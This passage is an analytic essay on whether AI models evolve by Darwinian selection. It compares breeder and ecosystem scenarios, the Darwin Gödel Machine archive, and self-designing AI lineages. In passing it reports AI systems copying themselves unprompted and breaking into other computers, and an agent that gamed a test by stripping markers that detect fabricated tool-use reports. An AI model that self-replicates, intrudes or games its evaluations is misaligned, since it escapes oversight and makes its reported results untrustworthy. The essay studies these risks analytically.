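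Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI developers borrow so freely from each other that lines of descent become tangled and selection weakens. This argument is weaker, because a model with several known parents is like a cornet with borrowed valves, and selection is impaired only when there are too many parents to identify.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI*. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

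One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that nobody chooses among the programs, but they remain safely inside the simulation. Selection can therefore be unsupervised even where people could switch off the simulation.

Both sides distinguish supervised from unsupervised selection in nearly the same way, but they disagree about how close AI is to unsupervised selection. Müller's team gives several reasons for thinking it is close. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect anyone's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect it. AI systems can also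 inherit acquired improvements and improve by design instead of depending on useful mutations, according to the same announcement.

Müller's team sees improvement by design as a reason why AI could evolve alarmingly fast, while Boudry and Friederich see it as a reason why the process is less Darwinian. Both can be right, because in the Price equation a large transmission term makes the average trait value change faster and reduces the share of that change due to selection.

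Müller's team also points to models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry and Friederich seem to assume that somebody is in charge, but with these models, users, hobbyists and competitors all decide separately what to copy. The team writes that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that most of the history of husbandry looks like this, since thousands of people who never coordinated their choices, and often weren't trying to improve anything, produced medieval crops and dog breeds.

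Darwin's idea of unconscious selection seems to describe these models best. Suppose a thousand people each modify a model, share the result, and next time build on whichever shared version they liked most. Boudry is right that such selection isn't blind, since a person makes every decision to copy. But controlling each step doesn't give people control over the population. Nobody decides which family of models will grow, and the company that released the original cannot recall it. The families that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face grew in roughly this way.

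Boudry then condensed these arguments into a letter to the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by what the systems do, so they may miss rare and serious faults. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accepted that this ability did not evolve, but said that it makes a shift from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario possible.

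On the first point, Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that for thousands of years breeders chose plants and animals by their visible traits without knowing any genetics. This is a good answer to whether such choosing counts as domestication, but it weakens the claim that foresight directs the process. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders who can't tell what else will come with a trait direct only part of what happens.

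Self-copying supplies only one of the conditions, since selection cannot act on identical copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a fuller test of whether a system can "become a lineage". They would check whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in them, whether anything changes what persists, and whether rewards, markets or survival favour some versions. They would also check what the system can access, such as web browsers and cloud computers.

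The first four checks closely match the conditions for a Darwinian population, except that they require a system to reproduce by itself. That requirement makes sense for regulators worried about losing control, but it is too strict as a test of whether something can evolve, because viruses need a cell to copy them and prompts need a person or a program.

Cancer is a precedent for a population that escapes control. The cells of a body already divide and vary, but their lineages normally end when the body dies. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have evolved for many generations since the original animal died. Those cells already had most of what they needed, and they gained a way to outlast the body that had kept them in check. The equivalent for an AI model would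 be copies that kept running, changing and multiplying after everyone had stopped maintaining them.

### An archive of coding agents

The two sides reach opposite conclusions about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that produces AI agents for writing software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that the system keeps an archive of agents instead of improving a single one. In each round, the system picks some agents as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents and keeps only those that are workable and interestingly different. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), this produces a growing tree that explores several lines of development at once.

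A language model supplies the variation by rewriting the code. Selection depends mainly on two sets of tests that people wrote, one on fixing software bugs and the other on solving coding challenges. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents cannot change those rules.

Müller's team thinks techniques like this are moving slowly towards an ecosystem scenario, because the agents get better both at passing tests and at rewriting agents. Boudry thinks they are nowhere near it, since people set every test and no agent reproduces outside the system. He borrows a comparison from the AI model Claude, which likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

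| Population | Source of new variants | What decides which ones reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in a kennel | Mutation and the mixing of genes | The breeder's preferences |
| Prompts in the simulated market | A model that doesn't know the payment rules | Profits, under rules the researchers set |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model trying to improve the code | Mainly scores on tests that people wrote |
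| Downloadable models | Developers who fine-tune and merge | Many separate users and developers |
| Tierra | Random changes to the programs | Competition for memory and processing time |

The agents form a Darwinian population, although Boudry is right about who sets the tests. Each inherits most of its code from a parent, and some have more offspring because their own code works better. It is less clear how much of their improvement comes from selection.

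Suppose an archive holds three agents that solve 20, 30 and 40 percent of the test problems. The system uses the best one as a parent four times and the others once each, and every rewrite adds 2 percentage points. The six new agents average 37 percent, compared with 30 for the old ones. By the Price equation, selection accounts for 5 of those 7 points and rewriting for 2. If every rewrite added 20 points, selection would still contribute 5, but rewriting would account for four fifths of the improvement. The population would meet the conditions equally well in both cases, but selection accounts for a smaller share of the improvement as the language model gets better at rewriting.

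A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent can therefore have more offspring if its earlier ones performed well. This is methodical selection, as when cattle breeders judge a bull by its daughters' milk, but with unusually good records. Animals in the wild do not have extra young because their grandchildren succeed.

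### Adapting with less and less selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three ways a population might adjust to a change in its environment. In its model, every individual chooses between two actions. Only one succeeds in each generation, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members who choose each action matches how often that action succeeds.

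At first, one of the actions succeeds 40 percent of the time, and nearly everyone belongs to a lineage that chooses it 40 percent of the time. Then its success rate rises to 60 percent. Only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses it 60 percent of the time.

In the Darwinian version, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The well-adapted lineage simply grows about 8 percent faster per generation than the other. In the Lamarckian version, members of the badly adapted lineage also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, which is guided variation under another name. In the agent-directed version, they first generate one or more variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning starts from there. The gap *g* then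 shrinks according to

*g*′ = (1 − *λ*)(1 − *ρU*)*g*

where *λ* is the fraction that learning closes, *ρ* is the largest fraction that one variant can close, and *U* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the luck of the best variant. With *λ* at 0.1, *ρ* at 0.5 and a single variant, search closes a quarter of the gap on average and learning closes a tenth of the rest, leaving 0.75 × 0.9, or about two thirds.

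The model measures how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses. This loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so reducing the loss to 1 percent of its starting value means reducing the gap to about a tenth of its own. That takes 145 generations on average in the Darwinian version, 22 in the Lamarckian one and 6.2 in the agent-directed one. Generating ten variants instead of one reduces the agent-directed average to 3.9.

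Natural selection operates in all three versions, but it explains less and less of the outcome. As the badly adapted lineage learns, the two lineages come to behave alike and grow at nearly the same rate, so there is little difference for selection to act on. Learning succeeds even if nobody starts with the new behaviour. The variants that the evaluator rejects leave no descendants, so they resemble an inventor's discarded sketches more than members of a population. The comparison is somewhat biased against the Darwinian version, because that version has no mutations, while the model assumes that learning and every variant lead in the right direction.

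Selection becomes important again when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose it rates 50 percent as the best behaviour when 60 percent is actually best. The searching lineage settles at 50 percent, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. The correct lineage grows faster, but by only about 2 percent per generation, so it takes over 500 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to 90 percent of the population.

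This correction is possible because reproduction in the model depends on what actually works, not on the evaluator's opinion. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't separate the two, because an agent's scores influence whether it becomes a parent. One agent got a perfect score on a test by removing the markers that researchers used to detect reports of tool use that never happened. Selection alone would favour a trick like this instead of correcting it. As with the poisonous potatoes, people can control the criteria for reproduction and still not get what they wanted.

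### When the designer is also a parent

An AI that designs its successor directs variation at least as much as a human engineer does. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect self-improving AI systems to be no more subject to blind selection than domesticated ones. They suggest that superintelligent machines would hardly leave their own development to trial and error.

An AI that designs other AIs can belong to the same population as its designs, unlike a person who carves fishhooks. Harris (2026) considers this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, where the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. Skill at design can then vary and pass from parent to offspring.

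Suppose two lines of AI systems both start with a score of 50, and each system designs its successor. Systems in the first line improve each successor by 1 point, and those in the second by 3. After five generations the scores are 55 and 65. If higher-scoring systems leave more copies, the second line will spread, along with its skill at design. Selection would then explain why good designers became common, even though a designer planned each improvement.

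Directed variation can therefore shift selection from the designs to the designers rather than eliminate it. This requires several competing lines, and designers that pass on their skill. A single AI that keeps replacing itself with a better version does not meet these conditions, because it is one system being revised and has no offspring.

Choice by members of a population also differs from choice by a breeder. Peahens choose among peacocks, but this doesn't make peafowl domesticated. Biologists count the peahens' choice as part of evolution because their preferences are themselves inherited and can change under selection. If AI systems chose which others to copy and passed on their preferences, peafowl would be a better comparison than dogs. Unlike peahens, though, AI systems might plan the future of their population.

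So far, people have given AI systems more control over variation than over selection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rule for choosing parents. If agents could rewrite that rule as well, it would be hard to argue that people were doing the selecting, even if people had written the first version.

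### Members that are not agents

Something can belong to a Darwinian population without being an agent. HIV evolves without wanting anything, and the prompts in the simulated market were only pieces of text. An AI could also pursue its own plans for years and not belong to such a population, if it left no offspring. Having descendants doesn't make something a person either, since bacteria have descendants, and people without children are still people.

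Boudry thinks people often start by talking about AI systems with goals and end up imagining creatures with animal-like drives. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler's point that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, with no lasting entity behind them. Such a system is a poor candidate for an organism, but each of its models may still have parents and offspring, just as the acacia and its ants had their own lineages although the combination did not.

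Rainey describes today's large AI systems as having "persistence without descent", because their developers retrain and update them instead of letting them reproduce. This description fits a service run by one company better than downloadable models, which can have long lines of descent. Rainey also asks what would make a human being and an AI system into a single evolving individual. The two would have to reproduce as a pair, not just depend on each other, for example if every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used.

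The same could happen to firms. Suppose a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, and someone copied that system to a new site, where it recruited its own staff. The new firm would have a parent, which few firms have now, and would resemble that parent in ways it could pass on. If some firms founded more successors than others because of how they worked, they would form a Darwinian population, though this would not make them any more like persons than they are today.
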